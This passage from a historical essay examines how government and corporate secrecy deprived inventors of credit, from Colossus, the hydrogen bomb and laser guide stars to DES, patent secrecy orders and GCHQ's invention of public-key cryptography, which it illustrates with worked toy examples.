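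Brian Randell, a computer scientist at Newcastle who studied the history of computing, got the story released. He recounts in *Ultra revelations* that the first popular books about Bletchley Park gave him an excuse to ask the government about Colossus again. In July 1975 he received permission to investigate the project and publish what he found. According to Ward (2013), in *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*, the official release consisted of only a few photographs and a short statement naming Flowers and the mathematician Max Newman as the key designers. But officials also asked Randell to interview the people who had built the machine. He presented the results at a conference in Los Alamos in 1976, with Mauchly in the audience.

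Randell's interviews preserved much that the written record could not supply, because so many documents had been burned. The interviews came just in time, more than thirty years after the events. Newcastle gave Flowers an honorary doctorate in 1977, when he was 71.

Some of the credit had already gone to Turing. The IEEE Computer Society's *Thomas H. (Tommy) Flowers* calls Flowers the builder of a machine designed by Turing and others, although Cameron, writing for the same society, names Flowers as the designer. Peter Hilton, a mathematician who had worked at Bletchley, made a similar mistake in 1998. After Good corrected him, Hilton wrote that Flowers deserved "an enormous part of the credit" for the design and all the credit for the building (reproduced in the blog post *tommy flowers' diary*).

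Flowers's financial reward was small. An archived copy of Wikipedia's *Tommy Flowers* gives it as £1,000, which did not cover what he had spent on equipment and most of which he shared with his staff. According to the same article, the Bank of England refused him a loan to build another Colossus because it doubted that such a machine could work. The story would illustrate how secrecy can spoil a career, but it needs better evidence, because a central bank was an odd place for an engineer to seek a loan.

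Secrecy can also be blamed for too much. A biographer of Flowers, in a message to a mailing list for historians of computing, quotes him as saying that his downfall in the telephone industry came from refusing to use a computer when everyone else wanted one. The biographer adds that Flowers was bitter about his postwar career, and that this sometimes distorted what he told interviewers about the war. By the 1970s, much of what remained was the recollections of people who had waited a long time to be heard.

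### Garwin's hydrogen bomb design

An ordinary atomic bomb works by fission. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which can release far more energy. Designers at Los Alamos struggled to make this work until February 1951, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam proposed using the fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel. Edward Teller realized that radiation from the fission explosion could compress it. The two men wrote a joint secret report dated 9 March 1951 (American Nuclear Society, *The spark of the Super*, 2026). Physicists call the design the Teller–Ulam configuration.

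Someone still had to design a bomb based on that idea. In the summer of 1951 Teller asked Garwin, a 23-year-old physicist visiting from the University of Chicago, to design an experiment to demonstrate the idea. In 1952, on a Pacific atoll, the laboratory exploded a device based on his design. Its yield was 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*.

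For decades the public argument over credit for the hydrogen bomb was about Teller and Ulam. In 1979 Teller recorded his recollections with the physicist George Keyworth, and the recording stayed private until The New York Times obtained a transcript in 2001. In the recording, Teller said "that first design was made by Dick Garwin" (IEEE Spectrum, 2024). The Times published the story that April, and Garwin discussed it the same day in NPR's *H-Bomb* (2001) and said he regretted the bomb's creation. A later Times profile, reposted on a blog as *Richard Garwin* (2025), said the secret had been kept even from his family.

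Teller was not a neutral witness. In the same recording he played down the part of Ulam, his rival for the credit. The dated report bears both their names, so it is better evidence for Ulam than Teller's memory is against him. Praising Garwin, a young designer, did not weaken Teller's own claim to the idea, but Teller also had little to gain by inventing a contribution for him. Garwin described his role in the design in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Richard Garwin's Interview* (2008).

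The missing credit seems to have done Garwin little harm. He had a long public career at IBM, advised presidents and became well known as a critic of missile defence. He could build his reputation on other work, and the officials who asked for his advice could learn what he had done in 1951. Rejewski, who worked in a factory office, had neither advantage.

### How secret institutions give credit

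Most weapons scientists spent whole careers on secret work, so the laboratories had to find ways to recognise it. *Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000) describes how scientists and managers in the American national laboratories adapted to Cold War secrecy by building a classified community, with its own conferences, publications and interlocking committees. The codebreakers did the same. The National Security Agency, GCHQ's American counterpart, started a classified *Technical Journal* in 1956, and a society of its mathematicians held essay contests with prizes. Some universities accepted classified theses and had examiners with security clearances read them. Inside such a community, a scientist could get criticism from colleagues, win prizes for papers and become head of a division.

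Bomb designers faced a stricter check than peer review, because they predicted a device's yield and then exploded it. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who did fieldwork at the Livermore weapons laboratory, found that designers gained standing by carrying out successful tests. The United States stopped testing in 1992, so the next generation lost the main way their elders had proved themselves. In an essay on three generations of designers, Gusterson (2005) argues that the first two followed the usual scientific pattern of a creative burst and then consolidation, and that the third did not complete it.

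*The Death of the Authors of Death*, Gusterson's 2003 chapter on the prestige of weapons scientists, appeared in a book on scientific authorship. The title fits because the public knows a warhead by a number, and perhaps by the laboratory that designed it, while the designers' names are known to their colleagues. A reputation among colleagues can secure a promotion, a better problem to work on or a place on an advisory committee, but it depends on people who remember the work and are still at the laboratory.

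Credit for secret work counts for much less outside the classified world. A former colleague who recommends a weapons scientist to a university can write only that he did excellent work on something secret. The Atomic Energy Commission publicly gave the weapon designer John Foster one of its first Lawrence Awards in 1960, but outsiders could not judge the work behind it. Outsiders also cannot find such work by searching. The historian of science Peter Galison, in *Removing Knowledge*, estimates that the Library of Congress holds about 7.5 billion pages and thinks the classified literature is probably much larger, though nobody knows its size.

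In interviews reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia said that secret work had isolated them. One recalled his doctoral adviser warning him that he would be lost to civilisation. Others said that academics refused to send them drafts of new papers. Most also regretted that their work had done nothing for their own disciplines, and internal prizes could not make up for that.

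A secret paper could be released through declassification. In *Secret science*, Manley (1950) tried to explain the procedure to authors who had to "stand by helplessly" while reviewers considered their papers. In the atomic energy programme, fellow scientists refereed these decisions, which helped, but authors could not decide for themselves to publish.

Even within the system, a scientist with a clearance may see only what his job requires, and in the most closely held projects perhaps a dozen people can recognise a result. The National Academies' *Collaboration in National Security and Classified Research* describes a workshop at which a speaker named Trewhella asked for effective review in every compartment of secret research.

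### Laser guide stars

In the 1980s Robert Fugate worked on a classified project on the blurring of stars, and he and his colleagues eventually persuaded the government to release it. Air of different temperatures bends starlight by different amounts, so a large telescope on the ground shows no more detail than a small one. In 1953 the astronomer Horace Babcock proposed a remedy, now called adaptive optics. A sensor measures the distortion in a bright star's light, and a computer bends a flexible mirror hundreds of times a second to cancel it. But the bright star has to be very close in the sky to whatever the astronomer wants to see. *Making Stars to See Stars* (Collins, 1992) reports that natural stars allow full correction at visible wavelengths over less than 1% of the sky. A laser guide star is an artificial star that can be placed where it is needed. The simpler kind is laser light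 scattered back by air molecules a few kilometres up. Light from this height misses some of the air that the star's light crosses, and the resulting error grows with the size of the telescope. The other kind greatly reduces this error by using a laser tuned to a yellow wavelength of 589 nanometres, which makes a natural layer of sodium atoms glow at about 90 kilometres. Both kinds still need a faint real star to correct the telescope's aim, because the air shifts the laser beam equally on the way up and down.

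The military wanted sharper pictures of satellites and better aim for laser weapons. Julius Feinleib, who ran a small optics company, had the idea on a Hawaiian mountaintop while watching a laser measure the clarity of the air, and he proposed it to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in 1981. Fugate tells the story in McCray's *Interview of Robert Fugate* (2000). David Fried, the leading theorist, first said the scheme would not work, but he wrote out the equations in his hotel room that night. About a month later, after running the numbers, he called to say that it might. In 1982 William Happer suggested the sodium layer in a report for JASON, a group of academic scientists who advise the Defense Department. Collins reports that some people at the JASON meeting regretted being unable to tell astronomers.

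Fugate's team at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico tested the first kind of guide star in 1983, by pointing a laser close to the star Polaris and comparing the distortions in the light from each. The results agreed well with Fried's theory. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested the sodium kind in 1984. DARPA had restricted the work so tightly that only ten or twelve people on Fugate's base knew of it, and perhaps 200 nationwide. Fugate thought highly of his colleagues, but he missed trying out ideas on anyone else.

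In 1985 two French astronomers, Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie, proposed laser guide stars in an open journal, without knowing of the American work. Feinleib had proposed them four years earlier, and Happer three. In 1987 Laird Thompson and Chester Gardner of the University of Illinois unknowingly began to repeat the secret experiments.

Fugate and his colleagues began pressing for release in 1988, with the rediscovery as one of their arguments. They told Wayne Van Citters, who was in charge of astronomical instruments at the National Science Foundation, what they had achieved, partly because reviewers were turning down proposals for adaptive optics as impossible. They argued that without release the public would pay for the same research twice. They also had to convince the Air Force and the Pentagon that release would do no harm, which Fugate found the hardest part. He added that astronomers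 would have ideas the military could use once they were free to discuss the problem. The application went up the chain of command and came back for changes several times. Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate who knew of the work through JASON, supported it. The easing of the Cold War probably helped more, and the Pentagon had also cancelled the programme for ground-based laser weapons that had needed the technique.

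Permission came in May 1991, a few days before the American Astronomical Society met in Seattle. On 27 May, Fugate told a packed room that laser guide stars worked and showed a double star whose image was blank without correction and sharp with it, according to Duffner's *Revolutionary Imaging*. Laird Thompson spoke next and, by Fugate's account, told the audience he had been thoroughly beaten and might as well sit down.

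The release came early enough for the American scientists to receive credit in their own names. Fugate's team and the Lincoln Laboratory team published papers in *Nature* that September. Most informed accounts now divide the credit. In *Sodium-layer Synthetic Beacons for Adaptive Optics*, Humphreys, Bradley and Herrmann name Feinleib and Happer as originators, say that several people apparently had the idea independently, and note that it first appeared in the open literature in 1985. Foy and Labeyrie are still credited with the first publication, which under the priority rule would have given them the credit for the discovery.

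Other accounts credit different people. Duffner, an Air Force historian, tells the story through Fugate and names neither Feinleib nor the French. In Web of Stories' 1998 recording *Claire Max and adaptive optics*, the physicist Freeman Dyson, a JASON member, said that the astronomer Claire Max had invented the laser guide star and persuaded the Air Force to release the work. According to Max's own account in UC Santa Cruz Magazine's *Claire Max laser focused* (2021), JASON reports had already suggested using sodium atoms, and she and a colleague took up the idea for astronomy after the release. She led the public work, which may be why Dyson also credited her with the invention. A scientist in San Diego complained in Physics Today's *Adaptive Optics* (1992) that Collins had left out a third experiment, which his group had carried out for the Navy in 1989 and 1990.

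By 1967 it was clear that American satellites built to watch for secret nuclear tests were also detecting bursts of gamma rays from space, but the military did not allow the news out until 1973, according to the same issue of *Physics Today* that carried Collins's report. Ray Klebesadel, Ian Strong and Roy Olson of Los Alamos then published the discovery, and astronomers still credit them with it. Few others could have made it, because it required a gamma-ray detector in orbit, whereas any astronomer interested in blurred stars might have thought of a laser guide star.

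## Company secrets and payment for silenced inventors, 1940s to now

Companies can deprive their scientists of credit for a discovery by keeping it secret, even without government involvement. In 1953 a Swedish company made diamonds but did not announce it. In 1974 a team at IBM knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers and kept it secret after talking to the National Security Agency. Other people later announced the same discoveries and received the credit. Governments also silence private inventors directly by putting secrecy orders on their patent applications, and sometimes pay them for the loss.

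### ASEA's diamonds

On 16 February 1953, Erik Lundblad of the Swedish electrical company ASEA pressed a parcel of carbon at 83,000 atmospheres and about 2,000°C for an hour. Inside he found diamond crystals no bigger than grains of sand. ASEA kept the result secret in case a competitor stole the method, according to *First Makers of Man Made Diamonds* (2007), a post on a jewellery blog.

General Electric announced its own diamonds in February 1955 and took the credit. The American engineering society ASME dates the first of them to 16 December 1954, when H. Tracy Hall made a diamond by a process that others could repeat. By that date, Lundblad was 22 months ahead, although the blog gives his lead as less than a year. Science Friday's *How The First Non-Natural Diamond Was Grown In A GE Lab* dates a colleague's independent check of Hall's method to 31 December 1953, but the end of 1954 fits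 better with an announcement six weeks later.

General Electric did not reveal its method either. Time's *Synthetic Diamonds* reported in 1955 that its scientists had used a giant press to squeeze a heated metal cup containing carbon and "other secret material". The American government had put a secrecy order on the company's patent applications, and when Hall left for a university he had to design a different press. The company published fuller details in *Nature* in 1959. The chemist Rodewald (1960) then recognised the process, in *Neues über die Diamantsynthese der General Electric Co*, as a high-pressure version of one the French chemist Henri Moissan had tried in the 1890s.

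General Electric's scientists therefore held the credit for more than four years before outsiders could read about their method. They could do this because the crystals were big enough for anyone to identify as diamond. ASEA also had crystals, so it could perhaps have claimed priority without revealing its method. But competitors would have learned from an announcement that diamonds could be made. When Ernest Oppenheimer, the chairman of the diamond company De Beers, heard General Electric's news, he decided that De Beers must make diamonds too. De Beers succeeded in 1958 and, as Time's *Synthetic Rivalry* reported, kept its success secret while it filed patent applications.

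The evidence for ASEA's claim comes mainly from the company itself. *140 Years of ASEA* (Moglestue and Pease, 2023), a history published in the company magazine of ASEA's successor, ABB, lists the first synthetic diamonds among the firm's achievements. According to the blog, ASEA did not repeat the experiment until after General Electric's announcement. If so, ASME is right to call Hall's process the first reproducible one, even if Lundblad made the first synthetic diamond. ASEA's late claim has won it some recognition, but General Electric still gets the main credit. Inside General Electric, Hall and his colleague Herbert Strong disagreed over how to divide the credit between Hall and the group.

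### IBM and differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between cash machines and a central computer. The cipher IBM designed became a US government standard in 1977, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). It scrambles a message 64 bits at a time in sixteen rounds, using a 56-bit key. In each round the computer mixes half of the bits with bits of the key and looks up the results in eight small tables, called S-boxes. The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for choosing the numbers in the tables. Many people suspected a hidden weakness that would let the National Security Agency, which had advised IBM, read encrypted messages.

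An attacker who has the cipher but not the key can still learn a good deal by encrypting two messages that differ in places he has chosen. The computer mixes in the key by flipping a message bit wherever the matching key bit is 1. Since it flips the same bits in both messages, the difference between them stays the same:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

Here a and b are the two messages, k is the key, and ⊕ marks the places where two strings of bits differ. The attacker therefore knows the difference between the two inputs to a table without knowing either input. The tables also turn some input differences into particular output differences more often than chance would. For example, 32 pairs of inputs to the first DES table differ by 110100. Eight of those pairs give outputs that differ by 0010, whereas an even spread over the sixteen possible output differences would give two. The attacker chains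 likely steps like this to predict the difference after the last round, then encrypts many pairs until one produces that difference. That pair probably followed the predicted path, which gives the attacker information about the key.

Two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir (the S in RSA), began working on this attack in 1988. Sean Murphy published the technique in 1990, in an attack on a Japanese cipher, and Biham and Shamir soon followed with several papers. Their attack on DES needs about 160 trillion chosen messages, far fewer than the 72 quadrillion possible keys, but the attacker has to get a machine that holds the secret key to encrypt every message.

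Four years later, Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the designers had known the method by 1974 and called it the "T attack". They built the tables to resist it. One rule was that, for any input difference, no more than eight of the 32 pairs could produce the same output difference, so each table that the difference reaches produces the predicted output difference at most one time in four. Other rules spread the difference to an average of at least 1.6 tables a round, or about 19 over twelve rounds. If the tables act independently, which is a simplification, the chance that a pair follows the whole path is at most (1/4)^19, or about one in 275 billion.

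The team kept quiet because the attack worked on many ciphers. After talking with the National Security Agency, they decided that explaining the tables would reveal the attack and weaken the American advantage in codebreaking.

Coppersmith had a stake in the story and warned readers that he had strong opinions about it, but his claim can be checked against the cipher's tables, which had been public since the 1970s. They resist the attack much better than randomly filled tables would, according to an old Wikipedia article on DES in the SolarSPELL digital library. Other cryptographers had worked out several of the design rules from the tables before he listed them. The published cipher therefore served as a dated record that nobody could have altered afterwards, but it cannot show who made the discovery. Coppersmith names ten developers without saying which of them first thought of the attack,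 and the tables would look the same if the agency had known of it before IBM did.

The disclosure improved the reputation of DES and its designers, but cryptographers still call the attack differential cryptanalysis and credit Biham and Shamir, who also wrote the first book on it, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993). Coppersmith himself used their terms and notation.

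### Money instead of credit

In 1940 Szilard had asked for extra pay for physicists who could not publish. After the war governments paid some inventors, though mostly for the use of their inventions. Britain appointed a Royal Commission on Awards to Inventors in 1919 and another in 1946. The second heard claims from people whose work the state had used, weighed each person's contribution and recommended a sum. Frank Whittle received £100,000 for the jet engine. John Randall, Harry Boot and James Sayers shared £36,000 for their work on the cavity magnetron, which made short-wave radar practical.

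In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 banned private patents on atomic weapons and on the production of their explosive material. In return, Congress provided for a Patent Compensation Board, where Lew Kowarski of Joliot's team testified in 1967. The Atomic Energy Commission paid Seaborg, Kennedy, Wahl and their colleague Emilio Segrè a total of $400,000 for their work on plutonium.

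After the First World War, the American inventor Edward Hebern patented a cipher machine with wired rotors, the principle also used in Enigma. In *Of riddles wrapped in Enigmas*, a review of Singh's history of codes, the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie (1999) complained that Singh had barely mentioned Hebern. Diffie wrote that the American government had essentially stolen Hebern's work under cover of military secrecy, and that this work led to SIGABA, the most secure mechanical cipher machine of the Second World War. Hebern died in 1952. His heirs claimed $50 million and settled for $30,000 in 1958. Congress gave more to the government's own codebreakers, voting $100,000 to William Friedman in 1956 and the same to Frank Rowlett in 1964 for inventions that were still secret.

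Credit consists of date, authorship, checking and career credit, and money can replace only some of the last, the income that a reputation would have brought. A payment does not establish when an invention was made, who made it or whether it works, although the officials who decide on an award may have to investigate all three. The British commission did so, and named the people it paid. That helped inventors whose work was already public, like Whittle. Friedman could show that Congress had thought his inventions worth $100,000, but he could not reveal what they were.

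A patent application preserves the date and the inventor's name even when it is secret. Friedman applied for a patent on a cipher machine in 1933, and the Patent Office granted it in 2000, 31 years after his death.

### How a secrecy order works

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made wartime powers over American patents permanent. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) describes the procedure. Patent Office staff screen each application for anything that might harm national security. They show any suspect application to the defence agencies if the government has no property interest in the invention. If the head of an agency believes disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent, and cannot question that opinion. The inventor may petition for the order's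 removal and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but may never learn why it was issued. Anyone who deliberately breaks an order can lose the patent, be fined $10,000 and be imprisoned for two years.

The mildest orders restrict exports and let the inventor disclose the invention for legitimate business purposes, while others require the application to be handled like any classified document. Each order lasts a year, but the office may renew it whenever an agency gives notice that the national interest still requires it (Federal Register, 2025). The law sets no limit on the number of renewals.

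Inventors have a right to compensation under 35 U.S.C. 183. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, distinguishes two ways to claim it. The first is to apply to the agency that asked for the secrecy order. An inventor can do this from the time the Patent Office confirms that it would otherwise grant the patent until six years after it grants it. The claim can cover harm done by the order, the government's use of the invention, or both. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it thinks fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. The second way is to go straight to court once the patent is granted, which cannot happen until the government lifts the order.

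The Patent Office had 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024, according to its figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. It issued 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before. Hansen (2026), a patent attorney, gives a later total of 6,543 in *Your patent sucks* but cites no source. Most orders cover inventions made by the government or its contractors. Officials issued 76 orders on private inventors, which they call "John Doe" orders, in the five years to September 2024.

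### How often inventors are paid

Few inventors ask for compensation. The House Committee on Government Operations heard that the Defense Department had received 29 claims since 1945, while a single military board had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders. The department had settled eight claims, five of them only after the inventor sued, and had denied ten. One claim had become the subject of a private bill in Congress, and the others were still open. The committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real", and Nestor still uses the phrase.

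The largest settlements went to big companies with patents on radar. International Telephone and Telegraph received $1 million in 1961, plus a licence initially worth up to $300,000 a year. General Electric received $400,000 in 1977 and another $875,000 for future use. The secrecy orders on both inventions had ended in 1945, and the government paid the companies largely because it had used their inventions.

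A private inventor has a harder time getting compensation if the government does not use the invention. He must show what he lost, but he has no sales to point to because he could not legally offer the invention to customers. Government lawyers have routinely made this argument, according to Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret*, a reprint of a 2016 Bloomberg story. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, settled with the Air Force for $63,000 in December 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. The Bloomberg story therefore slightly overstated the matter when it reported that private inventors had not succeeded in getting compensation.

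The Damnjanovics had also argued that the order violated their right to free speech. The court dismissed that claim because the Air Force had already lifted the order. For scientists seeking credit, the right to speak matters more than payment. Nestor finds almost no way to bring a free-speech claim while an order is in force.

Nestor also describes an inventor, Farag, who applied for a patent on what he claimed was a cheap, fast way to separate the uranium used in bombs, and asked the government to put a secrecy order on it. The government refused. Farag sued to force it to issue the order, and later asked for $500 million for the damage that an order would have done him. The court held that the danger was too remote for him to sue. An inventor who thinks his work is too dangerous to publish therefore has no right to compensation under the Act unless an agency agrees.

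Scientists who publish first mostly avoid secrecy orders. Nestor quotes a director of the National Security Agency as saying that there would have been no question of an order if one inventor had published in academic journals. Publishing usually earns scientists credit from colleagues, but they give up the chance of secrecy and, in many countries, a patent.

### The cost of wartime secrecy orders

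The American patent programme of the Second World War shows how large-scale secrecy orders affect inventors. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the roughly 11,200 orders that the Patent Office issued from 1940 to 1945. Using government archives, he identified 8,475 of the applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out the patents of the atomic bomb project, which stayed secret for much longer.

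Officials had chosen important inventions to keep secret. Those patents later drew 2.6 more citations on average than others of the same type and year, where the average was 4.6, so a simple comparison would have made secrecy look beneficial. Gross instead used the fact that the government lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945. An application from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months, though officials judged both by much the same standard. Secrecy delayed patents applied for in 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years, but hardly delayed those from 1945.

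Patents kept secret for longer drew fewer citations. A 2019 version of the study put the difference between secret patents filed in 1940 and those filed in 1945 at 15%, according to *Fact of the Week* (2019) from ITIF, a Washington think tank. In those years patent examiners added most of the citations, to mark earlier inventions that resembled a new one. The figure therefore measures how much later work resembled the secret inventions, and gives little indication of whether other inventors acknowledged them. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions.

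He also compared companies' patents before and after the war. Companies were more likely to stop patenting in a field if the government had made a larger share of their wartime applications in that field secret, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without a wartime research contract, which had no government customer. He also searched the product catalogues of one large company, Du Pont, for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 they were as common as the terms from other patents.

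The orders did keep inventions secret. New technical words from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in books until the war was over. Gross cannot tell from patent records whether the affected companies invented less or stopped applying for patents. He leans towards the first explanation, because large companies could have relied on trade secrets more easily, yet they reacted less. Officials had worried about the second possibility in August 1945, when they discussed whether a peacetime secrecy programme would lead inventors to hide their inventions. Congress created such a programme in 1951.

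## GCHQ invents public-key cryptography, 1969–1978

Three GCHQ employees worked out how two people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible in principle. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found two more in 1974. They called the idea non-secret encryption, but it is now called public-key cryptography. GCHQ neither published nor used the methods, and American researchers published the same ideas between 1976 and 1978.

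### The cost of delivering keys

With the ciphers of the 1960s, the sender and recipient of a message needed the same key. An enemy who obtained it could read everything, so each key had to reach its users by a safe route before they could communicate. In G-Research's *Cliff Cocks on the origins of public key cryptography* (2024), Cocks recalls that the armed forces were giving encryption devices to lower levels of command, and that staff still had to deliver every key by hand, store it carefully and destroy it securely. The number of keys can also grow much faster than the number of users. A network of 1,000 radios needs 499,500 keys if each pair has its own.

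According to Singh (1999), in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, the British military expected that every soldier would one day carry a radio, and at the beginning of 1969 it asked Ellis to look into the problem of delivering encryption keys. Ellis had studied physics and worked at the Post Office research station where Flowers built Colossus, and in 1965 he had moved to the part of GCHQ that protects British communications. Cutting the cost of delivering keys by even 10% would have made a significant difference to the military's security budget, but Ellis looked for a way to avoid delivering them at all.

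Cryptographers thought that two people could not communicate securely without sharing a secret key. Ellis (1970) set out their reasoning in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*. An interceptor can pick up everything that passes between the sender and the recipient, and may know how the cipher works. If the recipient can read the message and the interceptor can't, the recipient must know something that the interceptor doesn't. It seemed obvious that the sender must also know this secret, called the key, to encipher the message with it.

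### Noise on a telephone line

Ellis changed his mind after reading an American report from the Second World War. Bell Telephone Laboratories' *Final Report on Project C-43* (1944) covered ways to scramble speech and to unscramble the enemy's. In one scheme for telephone lines, the recipient drowns out the other person's speech by adding random noise to the line. Anyone tapping the line hears only noise, but the recipient's equipment can subtract the noise it added.

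The recipient makes the noise himself and keeps its form secret, even from the sender. Ellis concluded that taking part in the encipherment could be enough to put a recipient in a special position. An interceptor who also added noise would only spoil the message and give himself away.

The scheme gave telephone calls weak protection. The Bell engineers explained that it was useless for radio, because an interceptor close to the transmitter would hear strong speech and little noise. Later in the report they described a device that separates the signals travelling in each direction on a telephone line, so that a listener can hear the speech despite the noise. Ellis cited only the page that described the scheme. His argument held against an interceptor with the same equipment as the recipient, but not against one with that device. But he needed only the idea that the recipient could help to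 encipher the message.

In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, which GCHQ released in 1997, Ellis called the author of the Bell report unknown. The title page names W. Koenig as the person who prepared it, but Koenig was summarising about three years of work on the project. He did not record who first thought of adding noise at the receiving end, so the person whose idea led Ellis to public-key cryptography remains unidentified.

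### Ellis's three tables

Ellis next wondered whether the recipient could play the same part in an ordinary cipher, which works on digits. He recalled that the question came to him in bed one night and that the proof took only a few minutes. He treated a cipher machine as a look-up table, since a table listing the one output for each possible input describes the machine completely, however large the table might be. If a table with the right properties can exist, so can a machine with those properties.

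His system has three tables, and the interceptor may own copies of them all. M1 is a list that turns the recipient's key, k, into another number, x. M2 turns x and the message, p, into an enciphered message, z. M3 turns k and z back into p. The numbers in M1 and in each column of M2 are in random order, and M3 is arranged to undo M2. In a toy version with four keys and four messages (invented numbers), one exchange uses these columns:

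| Input | M1: key to x | M2, column for x = 4: message to z | M3, column for k = 3: z to message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The recipient picks 3 as his key, finds 4 beside it in M1 and sends 4. To send message 1, the sender looks in the column of M2 for x = 4, finds 2 beside message 1 and sends 2. The recipient looks up 2 in the column of M3 for his key and finds message 1. In modern terms, x is the public key and k the private key. Singh compares the public key to a padlock that Bob leaves at every post office. Anybody can snap it shut on a box, but only Bob has the key that opens it.

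The interceptor has heard the 4 and the 2. He can search the M2 column for the 2, or search M1 for the 4 to find the key. In a table this small, either search succeeds at once. If keys and messages are 100 bits long, he may have to check 2^100 entries, and their random order leaves him no shortcut. At a billion entries a second, the search could take about 40 trillion years.

The sender and recipient could not use such tables either, since M2 would need 2^200 entries. Ellis admitted that it might look like cheating to give them so large a table while assuming that the interceptor could not make 2^100 trials. He replied that nobody had to build the tables. They showed only that no theorem could rule out non-secret encryption, which left open the hope of a real machine that worked out each entry when needed. He stressed that he had proved non-secret encryption possible in theory and that a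 solution did not seem imminent.

GCHQ already had machines that could act as M1, turning one number into another from which nobody could work back to the first. It was also easy to make a good M2, but not one that only the recipient could undo. Ellis suggested looking for a process that could be undone only by someone who had reversed a particular function. If the function was hard to reverse, an interceptor could not undo the process, but a recipient who had chosen the starting number would already have the answer. Ellis had tried to find such a process and thought he had come close.

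In the lecture slides *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*, Cocks (2008) reports that GCHQ's chief mathematician saw no objection in principle to Ellis's idea but could not think of a way to implement it. Mathematicians and engineers studied the problem between 1970 and 1973 without finding a solution. Ellis, who by his own account was weak in number theory, left the search to them. His original report is stamped SECRET, so number theorists in universities could not help.

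### Cocks's scheme

Cocks joined GCHQ in September 1973, after giving up a doctorate in number theory at Oxford. About six weeks later his mentor, Nick Patterson, told him about Ellis's problem. According to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Patterson described it so mathematically that Cocks knew he needed a function that was easy to compute and hard to reverse. He thought of multiplying two large primes, which are hard to recover from their product. He told Singh that the solution took him no more than half an hour. He thinks it helped that he did not know how many people had already failed.

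Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, described the method in a few paragraphs:

1. The recipient picks two primes, P and Q, neither of which divides the other minus one. He multiplies them and sends the product, N.
2. The sender's message is a number, C, smaller than N. He raises it to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder, D. In symbols, D = C^N mod N, where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N.
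3. The recipient finds a number P′ for which P × P′ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by Q − 1, and a number Q′ for which Q × Q′ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by P − 1. He works out D^P′ mod Q and D^Q′ mod P. These are the remainders that the message itself leaves when divided by Q and by P, and only one number below N leaves both.

Suppose the recipient picks 7 and 11, so N is 77, and the sender wants to send the number 5. He sends:

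5^77 mod 77 = 3

Since 7 × 3 = 21, which leaves 1 when divided by 10, P′ is 3. Since 11 × 5 = 55, which leaves 1 when divided by 6, Q′ is 5. The recipient calculates:

3^3 mod 11 = 27 mod 11 = 5

3^5 mod 7 = 243 mod 7 = 5

The only number below 77 that leaves 5 in both cases is 5, which is the message.

This works because of Fermat's little theorem, which implies that raising a number to the power Q does not change its remainder on division by Q. The sender raised his message to the power P × Q, so the result leaves the same remainder on division by 11 as the message raised to the power 7. The theorem also means that the remainders of successive powers repeat every Q − 1 steps, here every ten. Raising the result to the power 3 makes the total power 21, which leaves the same remainder as the power 1. The same reasoning applies to division by 7.

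Anyone who factors 77 into 7 and 11 can do the same calculation, so real users need much larger primes. Cocks estimated that an interceptor would need roughly N^(1/4) steps to factor N, while the number of steps to encipher is only a small power of the number of digits in N. By that estimate, N would need about 400 bits, or 120 decimal digits, to make the interceptor do the 2^100 steps in Ellis's example. Mathematicians have since found much faster factoring methods, and users now choose far longer numbers.

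In the method that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published, the recipient chooses the power, e, and sends it along with N. He then finds a number d such that d × e leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (P − 1)(Q − 1), and raises the enciphered message to the power d. Cocks's method is the special case where e is N. In the example, (P − 1)(Q − 1) is 60 and e is 77, so d is 53, and 3^53 mod 77 is again 5. The recipient can make enciphering faster by choosing a small e. With N = 77 he could choose 7, so the sender would raise his message to the 7th power instead of the 77th. Cocks's way of deciphering is quicker because it uses two small calculations instead of one large one, and Ellis notes that it became a well-known way of speeding up RSA.

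### Williamson's two schemes

In early 1974 Cocks described his method to Williamson, a school friend who had recently joined GCHQ. Williamson was suspicious and took the problem home, which was against the rules. He spent five hours looking for a mistake and found another method instead.

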